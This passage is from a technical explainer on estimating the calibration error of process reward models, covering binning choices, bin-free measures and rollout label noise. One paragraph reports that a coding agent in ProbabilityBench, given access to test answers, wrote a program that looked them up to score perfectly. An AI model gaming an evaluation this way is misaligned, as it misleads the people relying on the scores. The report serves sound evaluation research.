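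On real data nobody knows the true calibration error, so it is hard to tell which bins estimate it best. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, by Rebecca Roelofs and three colleagues at Google, uses simulated data instead. They chose a distribution of scores and a *calibration curve*, which gives the true success rate at each score. Together these determine the true error. The researchers then drew 1,000 datasets, computed each estimator on all of them, and compared each estimator's average with the true error.

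To keep the simulations realistic, they fitted the distributions and curves to ten image classifiers of the time, which combined four network designs with the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet datasets. Most of the score distributions were very lopsided. The fit for one CIFAR-10 network puts about 93 percent of scores in the highest of 15 equal-width bins, compared with about 59 percent for an ImageNet network.

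The team tested three binned estimators, each with equal-width and equal-mass bins, for six in total. The plug-in and debiased estimators used 15 bins, while a new method, the *monotonic sweep*, sets the number of bins automatically. The seventh estimator was a kernel method, which uses smooth weighted averages instead of bins.

Equal-mass bins gave lower bias for all three binned estimators on all three datasets, with the smallest advantage on ImageNet. On the fitted classifiers, which were miscalibrated, the equal-mass sweep had the lowest average absolute bias, at 0.35 percentage points against 0.50 for the debiased estimator. Bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, where the debiased estimator did better than the sweep. The kernel method had the least bias on those models but by far the most on the fitted classifiers, so Roelofs and colleagues ruled it out.

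They also tested whether a better estimator leads to better decisions. For each of the ten classifiers, an evaluator chose between temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the success rate of its bin. Using the plug-in estimator, the evaluator picked the right method for 3 of the 10 classifiers, about as often as by choosing at random. Using the sweep, the evaluator picked the right method for 7, including those 3.

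This is encouraging for the sweep but not conclusive. The ten networks share three test sets, and a difference of four cases could be luck. Also, the "right" method was the one with the lowest error according to fitted curves, and all the curves in the fitted families were monotonic, as the sweep assumes.

In a further simulation with evenly spread scores and a 5 percent rate of false alarms, even the better estimator needed more than 10,000 samples to reliably detect a true error of 0.02. With fewer than 500 samples, the error had to exceed 0.10 to be detected reliably. Each sample was a single outcome, so running eight rollouts per state would make errors somewhat easier to detect.

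### How the monotonic sweep works

The sweep assumes that the true success rate never falls as the score rises. It starts with two bins and adds one at a time, checking each time that the mean label never falls from one bin to the next. At the first violation it stops and uses the previous number of bins.

| Number of bins | Mean label in each bin | In order? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35, 0.65 | yes |
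| 3 | 0.24, 0.49, 0.77 | yes |
| 4 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.48, 0.82 | no |

Here the sweep would stop at three bins. The drop from 0.50 to 0.48 contradicts the assumption, so the method treats the bins as too small to average out the noise. More states or more rollouts reduce the noise, so the sweep can usually reach a higher number of bins before a drop appears. If the model is perfectly calibrated, however, four bins or fewer give the least bias, and the sweep tends to choose too many.

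Roelofs and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that a model trained to maximise likelihood should have a rising calibration curve, given enough data. Their argument applies to a model tested on the outcome it learned to predict. A PRM trained to judge whether steps are correct may not meet that condition when it is tested on a policy's success rate. The forecasts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in ALFWorld, described earlier, tended to be higher in failed episodes than in successful ones.

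When the assumption fails, the sweep can miss a large error. Suppose half the states have a score of 0.3 and succeed 70 percent of the time, and the other half have a score of 0.7 and succeed 30 percent of the time. With two bins, the success rate falls as the score rises, so the sweep falls back to one bin, where the average score and the average success rate are both 0.5. The estimated error is then zero, but the true error is 0.4.

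### Why equal-mass bins help with squared errors

All of these simulations measured the root mean square of the gaps, while the usual ECE averages their absolute values, and this difference affects the choice of bins.

Suppose a calibrated model scores N = 1,000 states, which we group into ten equal-width bins. The top bin holds 910 states, and the standard deviation of score minus label there is σ = 0.15. The other nine bins hold 10 states each, with σ = 0.45. With one rollout per state, these standard deviations correspond to success rates of about 0.98 in the top bin and 0.72 or 0.28 in the others.

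Noise adds σ²/n to the squared gap of a bin with n states, and the bin has a weight of n/N. The n cancels, so each bin adds σ²/N to the total no matter how many states it holds:

equal width: (0.15² + 9 × 0.45²) / 1,000 = 0.0018.

Nearly all of this comes from the nine sparse bins, which hold only 9 percent of the states. With equal-mass bins of 100 states, those 90 states share the lowest bin with 10 of the others, and the average variance there is 0.1845. The other nine bins have σ = 0.15, so

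equal mass: (0.1845 + 9 × 0.15²) / 1,000 = 0.0004.

The square root, which is on the same scale as the scores, falls from 0.043 to 0.020. Equal-mass bins help here because most of them fall where the labels are least noisy.

For the absolute error, a bin contributes 0.8 × σ × √n / N to the noise floor. Sparse bins now contribute less because they hold few states.

| | Equal-width bins | Equal-mass bins |
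|---|---|---|
| Bias in squared error | 0.0018 | 0.0004 |
| Floor in absolute error | 0.0138 | 0.0142 |

The advantage of equal-mass bins has disappeared. If σ were 0.3 in every bin, the squared bias would be 0.0009 under both schemes, but the absolute floor would be 0.014 with equal-width bins and 0.024 with equal-mass bins. When σ is the same in every bin and the number of bins is fixed, equal-mass bins give the highest possible floor. Roelofs and colleagues leave the absolute error to future work, so their advice to prefer equal-mass bins does not automatically carry over to the usual ECE.

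A PRM is also less likely than a good image classifier to have labels that vary little in its top bin. The PRM that scored at least 480 MATH500 questions at 0.99 or above was given only the questions, so its scores were the same for every policy, but the policies' average success rates ranged from 23 to 80 percent. For the weaker policies, the labels in the top bin must vary a good deal, even though the scores there are all close to 1.

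Equal-mass bins also divide a crowded range of scores finely, so errors of opposite sign are less likely to cancel there. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that most confidences of convolutional networks fall into one or two of 15 equal-width bins, and that this made some of its error estimates too low. But the lowest equal-mass bin in the example covers every score from 0 to somewhere above 0.9, so errors among hard problems can cancel inside it. Overestimates on these problems do the most harm to sampling budgets.

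Equal-mass bins also make it easier to compare a PRM before and after recalibration. Temperature scaling changes the scores but not their order, so every state stays in the same bin, whereas with equal-width bins many states would move. This may partly explain a result from Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019). *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* ranked recalibration methods for a CIFAR-10 network using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins, and the rankings were much more consistent with equal-mass bins. But when the paper varied other choices, such as whether to use squared or absolute errors, equal-width measures agreed slightly better with one another on all three datasets it used.

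If a dataset has several prefixes per question, bins with equal numbers of states can still differ in noise, so the evaluator should also report the number of questions in each bin.

### What happens when every bin has the same weight

Some papers also report an *average calibration error* (ACE), which is the plain average of the gaps over the bins:

ACE = (1/B) × Σ over bins of | mean score − mean label |.

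With equal-mass bins this is the same as ECE, as *h-calibration* (2025) points out. With equal-width bins it can be very different, because a bin with ten states counts as much as one with 910. The same abbreviation also stands for the *adaptive calibration error* of Nixon and colleagues, which uses equal-mass bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) uses the abbreviation in this second sense.

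Equal weights magnify the noise in sparse bins. A calibrated bin adds about 0.8 × σ / (B√n) to the expected ACE. This contribution grows as the number of states in the bin falls, whereas the bin's contribution to ECE shrinks. In the example with 910 states in the top bin, the floor of ACE is about 0.10, seven times the floor of ECE, and nearly all of the ACE floor comes from 90 states.

Park and colleagues report an ECE of 0.0041 and an ACE of 0.1306 for their recalibrated PRM on Llama-3.2-1B's solutions to 60 problems from the AIME, a harder competition. The small model almost never solved these problems, so most of the recalibrated scores were probably close to zero, and a few higher-scoring states could account for most of the ACE.

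Recalibration can lower ECE while raising ACE. On MATH500 with Qwen-2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.098 to 0.086 but ACE rose from 0.098 to 0.123. Before recalibration, ECE and ACE matched to four decimals for all six language models on this benchmark, as they would if every bin held the same number of states. Recalibration may have left some bins sparse. Without the bin counts, a reader can't tell whether the rise in ACE reflects real errors at rare scores or noise.

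An evaluator may have good reason to care about rare scores, for example when they trigger an expensive decision. Unlike changing the weights, sampling more states with those scores would supply the missing data.

### Choosing the number of bins

Using more bins reveals hidden errors but also adds noise. The table shows the expected ECE for two PRMs with 500 independent states, evenly spread scores and σ = 0.2, a plausible value for eight rollouts per state. One PRM is calibrated, and the other is overconfident at both ends. The overconfident PRM's gap rises steadily from −0.2 at a score of 0 to +0.2 at a score of 1, so its true error is 0.10.

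| Bins | Calibrated PRM | Overconfident PRM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.102 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.104 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.120 |

With one bin, the overconfident PRM looks almost perfectly calibrated because its overestimates and underestimates cancel. Five bins reveal nearly all of the error, because errors then cancel only within the bin where their sign changes. An error that changed sign many times would need more bins.

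Binning underestimates the squared error whenever the gap varies within a bin. Sun and colleagues show that, for their debiased estimator, this underestimate shrinks like 1/B² with the number of bins B if the gap changes at a limited rate, so doubling the number of bins cuts it to about a quarter.

The best number of bins depends on the dataset. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the number that gave the least bias grew with the sample size and also depended on the score distribution and the calibration curve. The evaluator doesn't know the calibration curve beforehand, since the purpose of the measurement is to learn about it.

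Reporting ECE with several numbers of bins, such as 5, 10, 20 and 50, is therefore more informative. If the plug-in ECE grows roughly like √B, as it does for the calibrated PRM in the table, most of it is probably noise, whereas if it hardly changes, most of it is probably real miscalibration. A debiased estimate that keeps rising as the bins get narrower suggests that errors cancel within the wider bins.

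The evaluator should choose these numbers and the type of bin before looking at the labels. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues warn that the freedom to choose bins lets an analyst "fudge results", even without meaning to. For example, the developers of the calibrated PRM in the table could report an ECE of 0.016 with 5 bins or 0.050 with 50. Equal-mass edges cause no problem here because they depend only on the scores. The sweep uses the labels, but it follows a fixed rule, so an evaluator who commits to it in advance has no choices left to make.

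## Measures of calibration that use no bins

Binning is a workaround for a problem in the definition of calibration error, which can change a lot when the scores change only slightly. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, illustrate this with two states, one from which the policy always fails and one from which it always succeeds. A model that scores both at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because the policy succeeds from half of the states with that score. If the first score moves to 0.499 and the second to 0.501, the states no longer share a score, and the calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.499. Binned ECE has a similar problem because it depends on the number of bins. For the new scores, it is 0 with an odd number of equal-width bins, since both states fall into the middle bin, and 0.499 with an even number, since a bin edge separates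 them.

Calibration error is also impossible to estimate from finite data without assumptions about how the success rate changes with the score. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that if a model's scores can take any value near 0.5, then for every estimator of the squared calibration error there is some distribution on which the estimator's average differs from the true value by at least 0.125, however large the sample.

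Extra rollouts don't solve this problem. Suppose all the scores are close to 0.5, no two are equal, and half of the states have p = 0.2 and the other half p = 0.8. If the two groups are scattered at random across the scores, the model is calibrated and the variation is grouping loss. But the success probability could also be a function of the score that alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 over tiny intervals, and then the calibration error is about 0.3. With only one state at each score, unlimited rollouts would produce the same data in both cases. An evaluator therefore has to assume that the success probability doesn't change too sharply with the score, or measure something other than calibration error.

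### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring how far the scores would have to move to become calibrated:

distance from calibration = minimum over calibrated models g of E | v(s) − g(s) |.

In the two-state example the distance is 0.001, because moving both scores to 0.5 makes the model calibrated. Ordinary calibration error is an upper bound on this distance, because replacing each score v with c, the average success probability of the states with that score, gives a calibrated model whose distance from the original equals the ordinary calibration error.

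The minimum is hard to compute, and it depends on the states, because g may give different scores to two states that share a v. A version called the *lower distance* needs only the scores and labels. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025), the lower distance is at most the true distance and at least one sixteenth of the square of the true distance. A lower distance of 0.01 is therefore compatible with a true distance of up to 0.4. Błasiok and colleagues prove that any measure based only on scores and labels has a quadratic gap like this.

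The *smooth calibration error* is within a factor of two of the lower distance and easier to compute:

smooth calibration error = maximum over w of E[ (v − label) × w(v) ].

Here w is a weight between −1 and 1 that changes with the score at a slope of at most 1. Without the slope limit, the best w would be +1 where the PRM overestimates and −1 where it underestimates, and the formula would give the ordinary calibration error. The limit forces scores of 0.499 and 0.501 to have nearly the same weight, so the error in the two-state example is only about 0.0005. The formula is linear in the label, so it can use fractional rollout labels unchanged. In a finite sample, however, the best w partly fits the noise, so even a perfect PRM gets a positive error.

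Evaluators who want to keep bins can shift all the edges by one random amount and add the average bin width to the ECE. Błasiok and colleagues show that the sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, but with ten bins it is always at least 0.1.

### Kernel measures

A kernel measure compares every pair of states and gives more weight to pairs with similar scores:

squared kernel error = average over pairs of (labelᵢ − vᵢ)(labelⱼ − vⱼ) × exp(−|vᵢ − vⱼ|).

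The exponential weight is the *Laplace kernel*. Błasiok and colleagues prove that with this kernel the error is small exactly when the distance from calibration is small, which does not hold for the more familiar Gaussian kernel. Rollout fractions can again be used unchanged. If the evaluator averages only over pairs from different questions, as in the debiased estimator, the expected squared kernel error of a calibrated PRM is zero. The kernel error is not quite on the scale of the scores. If scores are evenly spread and all 0.1 too high, it is 0.086.

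Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, instead smooth the differences between labels and scores with a Gaussian kernel and then take absolute values:

smooth ECE = ∫ | (1/n) × Σ K_h(t, vᵢ)(labelᵢ − vᵢ) | dt.

The kernel K_h reflects at 0 and 1, so no weight falls outside the range of scores. Its width h serves the same purpose as the bin width in a binned measure. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* explains, the method sets h equal to the smooth ECE itself, which a binary search can find quickly.

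This leaves the evaluator nothing to tune, but noise still raises the smooth ECE. For the perfect PRM with 500 states and 8 rollouts each, the expected smooth ECE is about 0.02, slightly above the 0.016 expected with ten bins. Because h shrinks as data accumulate, this noise floor falls only with the cube root of the number of states, so halving it takes eight times as many states.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) removes the jumps by adding random noise to the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. The estimation error is then on the order of 1/√(nσ), where σ is the scale of the noise. The paper compares choosing σ to choosing a kernel width. Smoothing also works for reliability diagrams. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) drew a smoothed diagram using pseudo-labels in place of outcomes and a kernel width of 0.1, and the curve mostly agreed with the binned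 version.

### Cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid both bins and kernels by sorting the states by score and keeping a running total of label minus score:

C_k = (1/n) × Σ over the k lowest-scoring states of (label − score).

A calibrated model's total stays close to zero. The total falls where the PRM overestimates, and the slope gives the size of the overestimate. The table adds two states, G and H, to the six from the first section.

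| State | Score | Passes out of 8 | Label minus score | C_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.20 | 3 | +0.175 | +0.022 |
| G | 0.30 | 2 | −0.050 | +0.016 |
| E | 0.40 | 3 | −0.025 | +0.013 |
| H | 0.50 | 3 | −0.125 | −0.003 |
| D | 0.60 | 3 | −0.225 | −0.031 |
| C | 0.70 | 4 | −0.200 | −0.056 |
| A | 0.80 | 5 | −0.175 | −0.078 |
| B | 0.90 | 8 | +0.100 | −0.066 |

The largest absolute value is 0.078, at state A. The range, from the highest point to the lowest, is 0.022 + 0.078 = 0.100. This range equals the largest total error over any run of neighbouring scores, here the overestimates from G to A.

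To judge whether such values are surprising, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues divide them by the standard deviation of the final total,

σ_n = √( Σ v(1 − v) ) / n.

With many states, a calibrated model's running total behaves like Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. After the division, the maximum averages 1.25 and the range averages 1.60. *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (2022) computes P-values for both from their known distributions. At the 5 percent level, the thresholds are 2.24 for the maximum and 2.50 for the range.

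The running total accepts rollout fractions unchanged, but σ_n does not, because v(1 − v) is the variance of a single 0/1 label. Among the states with score v, a calibrated model's rollout labels have variance t + w/K. With one rollout this is t + w, which must equal v(1 − v), so

t + w/K = v(1 − v) − w(1 − 1/K).

The null distribution is therefore narrower whenever K is above 1 and some states have uncertain outcomes. For the eight states, the 0/1 formula gives σ_n = 0.156 and a scaled range of 0.64, which would suggest a suspiciously good fit. If all eight scores were exactly right (t = 0), σ_n would be 0.055 and the scaled range would be 1.81, slightly above average. With t = 0.05, the values would be 0.092 and 1.08. None of these results is evidence of miscalibration, and eight states are too few to provide much.

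In a larger dataset, the wrong variance makes the test far too lenient. For the coarse PRM with 500 states and 8 rollouts, the maximum should count as significant above 0.027, but the 0/1 formula gives a threshold of 0.047. A PRM with scores 0.04 too high everywhere would usually pass. Replacing v(1 − v) with the squared difference between label and score corrects this when the states are independent. When questions contribute several prefixes, the evaluator can multiply all the differences from each question by the same random sign (+1 or −1), recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times with new signs to get the null distribution.

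Cumulative differences are better for detecting miscalibration than for measuring its size. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) recommends dividing by σ_n to assess significance but not effect size. Even without the division, the range of the cumulative differences depends on how the errors are arranged. For three PRMs with evenly spread scores and a calibration error of 0.10, the range is 0.10 if the PRM overestimates by 0.10 everywhere, 0.05 if the gap rises steadily from −0.2 to +0.2, and 0.005 if the gap alternates between −0.10 and +0.10 over twenty equal intervals. The measure also jumps from 0 to about 0.25 in the two-state example if tied states enter the total together.

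### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression, the method used to recalibrate scores in earlier sections, can also measure miscalibration. It goes through the states in order of increasing score and averages the labels of neighbouring states wherever the label falls as the score rises. In the table this happens only once, between F (label 0.375) and G (label 0.25). Both get a fitted value of 0.3125, and the other six states keep their labels.

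The fit splits the Brier score into three parts. Against the labels, the mean squared error is 0.0226 for the scores, 0.0010 for the fitted curve and 0.0486 for a constant forecast of the average label. Then

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

0.0226 = 0.0216 − 0.0476 + 0.0486.

Miscalibration is the reduction in error when the fitted curve replaces the scores. Discrimination is the further reduction in error when the curve replaces a constant forecast, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's error. The same definitions apply to rollout fractions, although the uncertainty term then depends on the number of rollouts, K.

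If all eight scores were exactly right, label noise alone would give a Brier score of about 0.0244, so the curve has mostly fitted the noise. This overfitting makes nearly all of the Brier score appear to be miscalibration. More data reduce it slowly. For the perfect PRM with 500 states and 8 rollouts, the fitted curve would still typically be off by about 0.03. An evaluator can fit the curve on half of the questions and compute the miscalibration term on the other half, which on average gives a lower bound on the squared calibration error.

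Like the monotonic sweep, the method assumes that success rates rise with the score, but it fails less badly when they don't. In the example with reversed success rates, the true squared error is 0.16. The miscalibration term is 0.12, while the sweep gives zero.

### Comparing neighbours

The ranking approach of Chatterjee and Barber also sorts the states by score, but it multiplies the differences of neighbours:

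rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (labelᵢ − vᵢ)(labelᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ₊₁).

Neighbours have almost the same score, so the product of their observed gaps estimates the squared gap at that score. The debiased estimator does the same for a whole bin, using pairs within it. For a calibrated model, the expected value of rankECE is exactly zero. For the eight states, rankECE is 0.0108, and its square root gives a typical gap of 0.10.

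On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total up-and-down movement of the gap as the score goes from 0 to 1. For the PRM whose gap rises from −0.2 to +0.2, V is 0.4, so with 500 states the shortfall is below 0.003. A jagged curve has a large V, which makes the bound loose, as the impossibility result implies it must be.

In simulations, Chatterjee and Barber found that rankECE came closer to the true squared error than binned estimates did, especially when the success rate oscillated with the score. The results were similar for four sentiment classifiers on samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews. However, these comparisons used the plug-in binned estimator, and rankECE is noisier than the debiased one. For the calibrated coarse PRM with 500 states, its standard deviation is about 0.0032, five times that of the debiased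 estimator with ten bins, because each state has only one or two partners and much less of the noise averages out.

The rankECE formula accepts rollout fractions, but the accompanying tests again assume 0/1 labels. This assumption causes a larger error than it does for cumulative sums, because rankECE multiplies two differences. With 8 rollouts and perfect scores, the assumed standard deviation is eight times too large. The evaluator should also leave out neighbours from the same question.

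### A truthful measure

On finite data, most calibration measures favour uninformative models. With the same 500 states and 8 rollouts each, a model that always predicts 0.5 has an expected binned ECE of about 0.012, compared with 0.016 for the perfect PRM. Hartline and colleagues call a measure *truthful* if predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. They show that the constant forecast also has an advantage under smooth calibration error and distance from calibration.

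Their alternative, the *averaged two-bin calibration error*, splits the states at a random threshold q and averages over all thresholds:

two-bin error = average over q of [ (Σ below q of (v − label))² + (Σ above q of (v − label))² ] / n².

It still uses bins, but there is no grid to choose. It is truthful because the sums are not divided by the number of states in each bin. Every state belongs to exactly one side of the threshold, and the variances of independent labels add up, so the expected noise is always

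(1/n²) × Σ p(1 − p)/K,

whatever the scores are. In the example, the perfect PRM has an expected two-bin error of 0.00004, and the constant forecast has 0.00021.

With several rollouts per state, the evaluator can estimate this noise from the labels, as in the section on debiased estimators. Subtracting it does not change the ranking of models. For the eight states, the two-bin error is 0.0050, of which an estimated 0.0036 is rollout noise.

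Hartline and colleagues prove that the measure changes continuously with the scores and can distinguish a calibrated model from one whose smooth calibration error is at least a constant divided by √n. No test can lower this threshold by more than a constant factor.

### Signal and noise compared

The table shows expected values for the two calibrated PRMs, each with 500 states and 8 rollouts. The last column gives the noise-free value for a PRM whose gap rises from −0.2 to +0.2.

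| Measure | Perfect PRM | Coarse PRM | PRM with true error 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE, ten bins | 0.016 | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| Smooth ECE | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.096 |
| Largest cumulative difference | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| Range of cumulative differences | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.050 |
| Two-bin error, square root | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.052 |

The cumulative measures have about half the noise of binned ECE, but they also capture only half of this PRM's error. A PRM's reported "calibration error" of 0.02 therefore means little without the name of the measure. Dropping the bins removes the arbitrary choice of binning but does not reduce the noise in the labels.

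### Certified upper bounds

An upper bound can guarantee that the calibration error is small. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) derives two such bounds for the ordinary absolute error, both valid at any sample size.

One bound assumes a known limit on the total variation of the calibration curve, which is the sum of its rises and falls. If the success rate never falls as the score rises, the total variation is at most 1. The method fits a piecewise-constant curve to one part of the data and measures the curve's average distance from the scores on another part. It then adds allowances for sampling error and for errors in the fitted curve.

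The other bound needs no assumption about the original curve. It comes from adding a small random perturbation to every score, which blends the success rates of nearby scores and so limits how steep the new curve can be. With a perturbation scale of 1/64, the slope is at most 32. In tests on movie reviews, spam and images, the perturbation hardly affected how well the classifiers ranked their cases. But the guarantee applies to the perturbed scores, so the system has to use them too.

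Ciosek and colleagues prove the bounds for 0/1 labels. Rollout fractions also lie between 0 and 1 and vary less, so the bounds should remain valid but be looser than necessary. The main obstacle is the amount of data the bounds need. On synthetic examples, the better bound took around 10 million samples to come within about 0.02 of the true error. Even with a single rollout per state, that is about 30 times the 320,000 generations in the earlier labelling example. The samples must also be independent.

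## The noise floor of the labels, and how to spend a rollout budget

Rollout noise averages out of calibration measures as states accumulate, but it stays in per-state error, which squares the difference for each state before averaging. For a state with K rollouts,

E(v − label)² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p)/K.

Averaged over the states, the last term is w/K. This is the label noise floor, the error that a perfect predictor would still appear to have. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, w is 1/6, so the floor is 0.021 at 8 rollouts. Since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, the floor at 8 rollouts is at most about 0.031.

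Real questions often have a lower floor. Yang and colleagues report the expected error of a baseline that draws its confidence at random between 0 and 1. That error equals 1/3 minus the average of label × (1 − label), so subtracting the error from 1/3 gives a close estimate of w. For their three language models, w is between 0.03 and 0.06 on MATH-500 and between 0.05 and 0.10 on AIME questions. With 8 rollouts, the floor would be between 0.003 and 0.012.

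### Subtracting the noise

The labels themselves show how large the noise is. Since a label has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/K,

E[ label × (1 − label) ] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/K = p(1 − p)(K − 1)/K.

Dividing by K − 1 gives exactly the noise term, so an unbiased estimate of (v − p)² is

corrected squared error = (v − label)² − label × (1 − label)/(K − 1).

Mimori, Sasada and colleagues derived this correction in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) for medical images that several experts had diagnosed, sometimes differently. They call the uncorrected version "severely biased". They also simulated a perfect predictor with evenly spread probabilities and only two or five labels per case. Noise alone adds 0.083 to the uncorrected estimate with two labels and 0.033 with five, and the corrected estimates were much closer to the true value of zero.

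With two rollouts, marked y₁ and y₂, the corrected error simplifies to a product:

(v − y₁)(v − y₂).

The two rollouts are independent, so the expected value of the product is (v − p)². With more rollouts, the corrected error is the average of this product over all pairs of rollouts from the state. The debiased estimator for bins applies the same idea to pairs of states.

An unbiased estimate of (v − p)² requires at least two rollouts. The expected value of any function f of a single rollout's outcome is f(0)(1 − p) + f(1)p, which is linear in p, whereas (v − p)² is quadratic.

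If a state has a score of 0.7 and 5 of its 8 rollouts succeed, the label is 0.625 and the squared difference is 0.0056. Subtracting the correction, 0.625 × 0.375/7 = 0.0335, leaves −0.028. A squared distance can't be negative, so this value isn't a useful estimate for the state. If the true success rate p were exactly 0.7, the corrected value would be negative about 55 percent of the time, whenever 5 or 6 rollouts succeeded. It would be 0.09 if all eight succeeded and 0.49 if all eight failed. Over many sets of 8 rollouts, the corrected value would average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

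The corrected error is informative only as an average over many states, and that average has to include the negative values. If an evaluator replaced them with zero, a correct score of 0.7 would have an average error of 0.014, more than half of the noise that the correction is meant to remove. Over 500 states with evenly spread success probabilities, the average corrected error of a perfect PRM has a standard deviation of only 0.0015.

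### Errors below the floor

An average corrected error well below zero means the uncorrected error is lower than a perfect predictor's should be. One possible cause is that the scores contain information about the particular rollouts used to compute the labels. A model that had memorised the labels would have an uncorrected error of zero and, in the example with 8 rollouts, a corrected error of about −0.021.

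*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with accuracy. A program generates the written cases, so the exact probability of each outcome given what the text reveals is known. In one test, a coding agent with access to the test answers had to write a program that predicts whether companies will default. The agent's program looked up the answers and was right every time, although the best possible expected accuracy on those cases was 97.5 percent. When it was scored against the exact probabilities, its expected accuracy was 96.1 percent.

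The floor may also be wrong if it comes from labels that a different process produced. In *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) use about 50 human labels per CIFAR-10 image to estimate the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. Their estimate was higher than the 0.05 percent error rate of an existing classifier, probably because people had labelled shrunken images, while the original labels came from the images before shrinking. Similarly, rollouts at temperature 1.0 give the wrong floor for labels sampled at 0.7.

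### Why the correction does not change rankings

Yang and colleagues compare a score's error against p with its error against the correctness of a single sampled answer. Their theorem states that, averaged over the questions,

error against p = expected error against one answer − average of p(1 − p).

The last term depends on the questions and the policy but not on the scores, so it is the same for every model that predicts this policy's success. The paper then shows that the estimated correction, label × (1 − label)/(K − 1), doesn't depend on the scores either. If an evaluator compares two models on the same states with the same labels, the correction subtracts the same number from each model's error and cannot change their order.

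Subtracting the noise floor can change how far apart two PRMs appear. Suppose their uncorrected errors are 0.030 and 0.040 on states with a floor of 0.021. The better PRM's error appears only a quarter lower. After the correction, the errors are 0.009 and 0.019, so the better PRM's error is less than half the other's.

The ranking is also reliable only when the value estimates are compared against the same labels. If one paper uses 8 rollouts and another uses 16, or if two PRMs predict the success of different policies, the noise floors differ and the uncorrected errors are not comparable.

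A fair comparison doesn't even need two rollouts per state. For scores v₁ and v₂ on the same state, the difference in squared error is

(v₁ − label)² − (v₂ − label)² = (v₁ − v₂)(v₁ + v₂ − 2 × label).

This difference is linear in the label, so its expected value is exactly the difference in true squared error at any K. For example, if one PRM is perfect and another's scores are all 0.1 too high, the true difference is 0.01. (A few of those scores would exceed 1, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.) On 500 states, the measured difference has a standard error of 0.0037 with one rollout per state and 0.0013 with eight.

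Luck can still reverse the order of two similar models. To test this, Yang and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question and drew smaller subsets from them, repeating the draw 1,000 times for each subset size. For most combinations of model and dataset, the errors and rankings were stable at 100 answers, and often with fewer. The test is somewhat lenient for the larger subsets because they contain most of the 200 answers used as the reference.

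Log-loss has a similar structure. Dai and colleagues note that a model's expected log-loss minus that of the true probabilities is the loss the model could still avoid. Log-loss is also linear in the label, so comparisons between models on shared labels are unbiased. But the expected log-loss of the true probabilities contains the logarithm of p, so no function of a fixed number of rollouts estimates that loss without bias.

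### Absolute differences have no such correction

Label noise keeps the average absolute difference between score and label above zero even for a perfect predictor, though this measure may seem more natural to report because it is on the same scale as the scores. If the success probabilities are evenly spread, a perfect predictor's average difference is about 0.11 with 8 rollouts and still about 0.03 with 100, because it falls only with the square root of K.

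An exact correction is impossible because |v − p| has a corner at p = v, which is also why the absolute gap of a bin can't be corrected exactly.

Measuring error by absolute difference can also favor a wrong score. Expected absolute loss is lowest at the median of the outcomes, whereas expected squared loss is lowest at their mean, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes in deriving its error measures. For a hard state with p = 0.05, all eight rollouts fail 66 percent of the time, so the median label is 0. A score of 0 has an expected absolute difference of 0.050 from the label, compared with 0.066 for the correct score of 0.05. A PRM could therefore improve its result by scoring difficult states as 0.

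Ushio and colleagues' work on the Bayes error helps explain where the bias is worst. For a state with success probability p, the best possible pass-or-fail guess is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Replacing p with the label makes the estimated error too low on average. If success probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the true average error is 0.25, but labels from eight rollouts give 0.222. With one rollout, the estimate is always zero because the label is either 0 or 1.

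They prove that the size of this bias is at most

p(1 − p) / (K × |2p − 1|).

The bias therefore shrinks like 1/K except at p = 0.5, where the function has a corner and the bias shrinks only like 1/√K. Simulations with 10 to 1,000 labels per case agreed with this. The bias fell roughly as K^−0.91 when the two classes formed partly separate clusters, and as K^−0.50 when every case had p = 0.5. For CIFAR-10, sorted into animals and everything else, the theory limits the bias to 0.00276 with 50 labels per image, compared with 0.557 under an earlier bound. The new limit uses the classifier's 0.05 percent error rate as an upper bound on the Bayes error.

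Their lemmas cover other functions as well. For |v − label|, they bound the upward bias by p(1 − p)/(2K|v − p|), which again shrinks like 1/K unless the score v is close to the true rate p. The corner is now at p = v, so the bias is largest for accurate scores, and noise makes good models look much worse while hardly affecting bad ones. For example, at p = 0.5 with 8 rollouts, a score of 0.8 has a true error of 0.3 and an average measured error of 0.306, while a score of 0.5 has a true error of 0 and an average measured error of 0.137.

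### Simulating a floor for any metric

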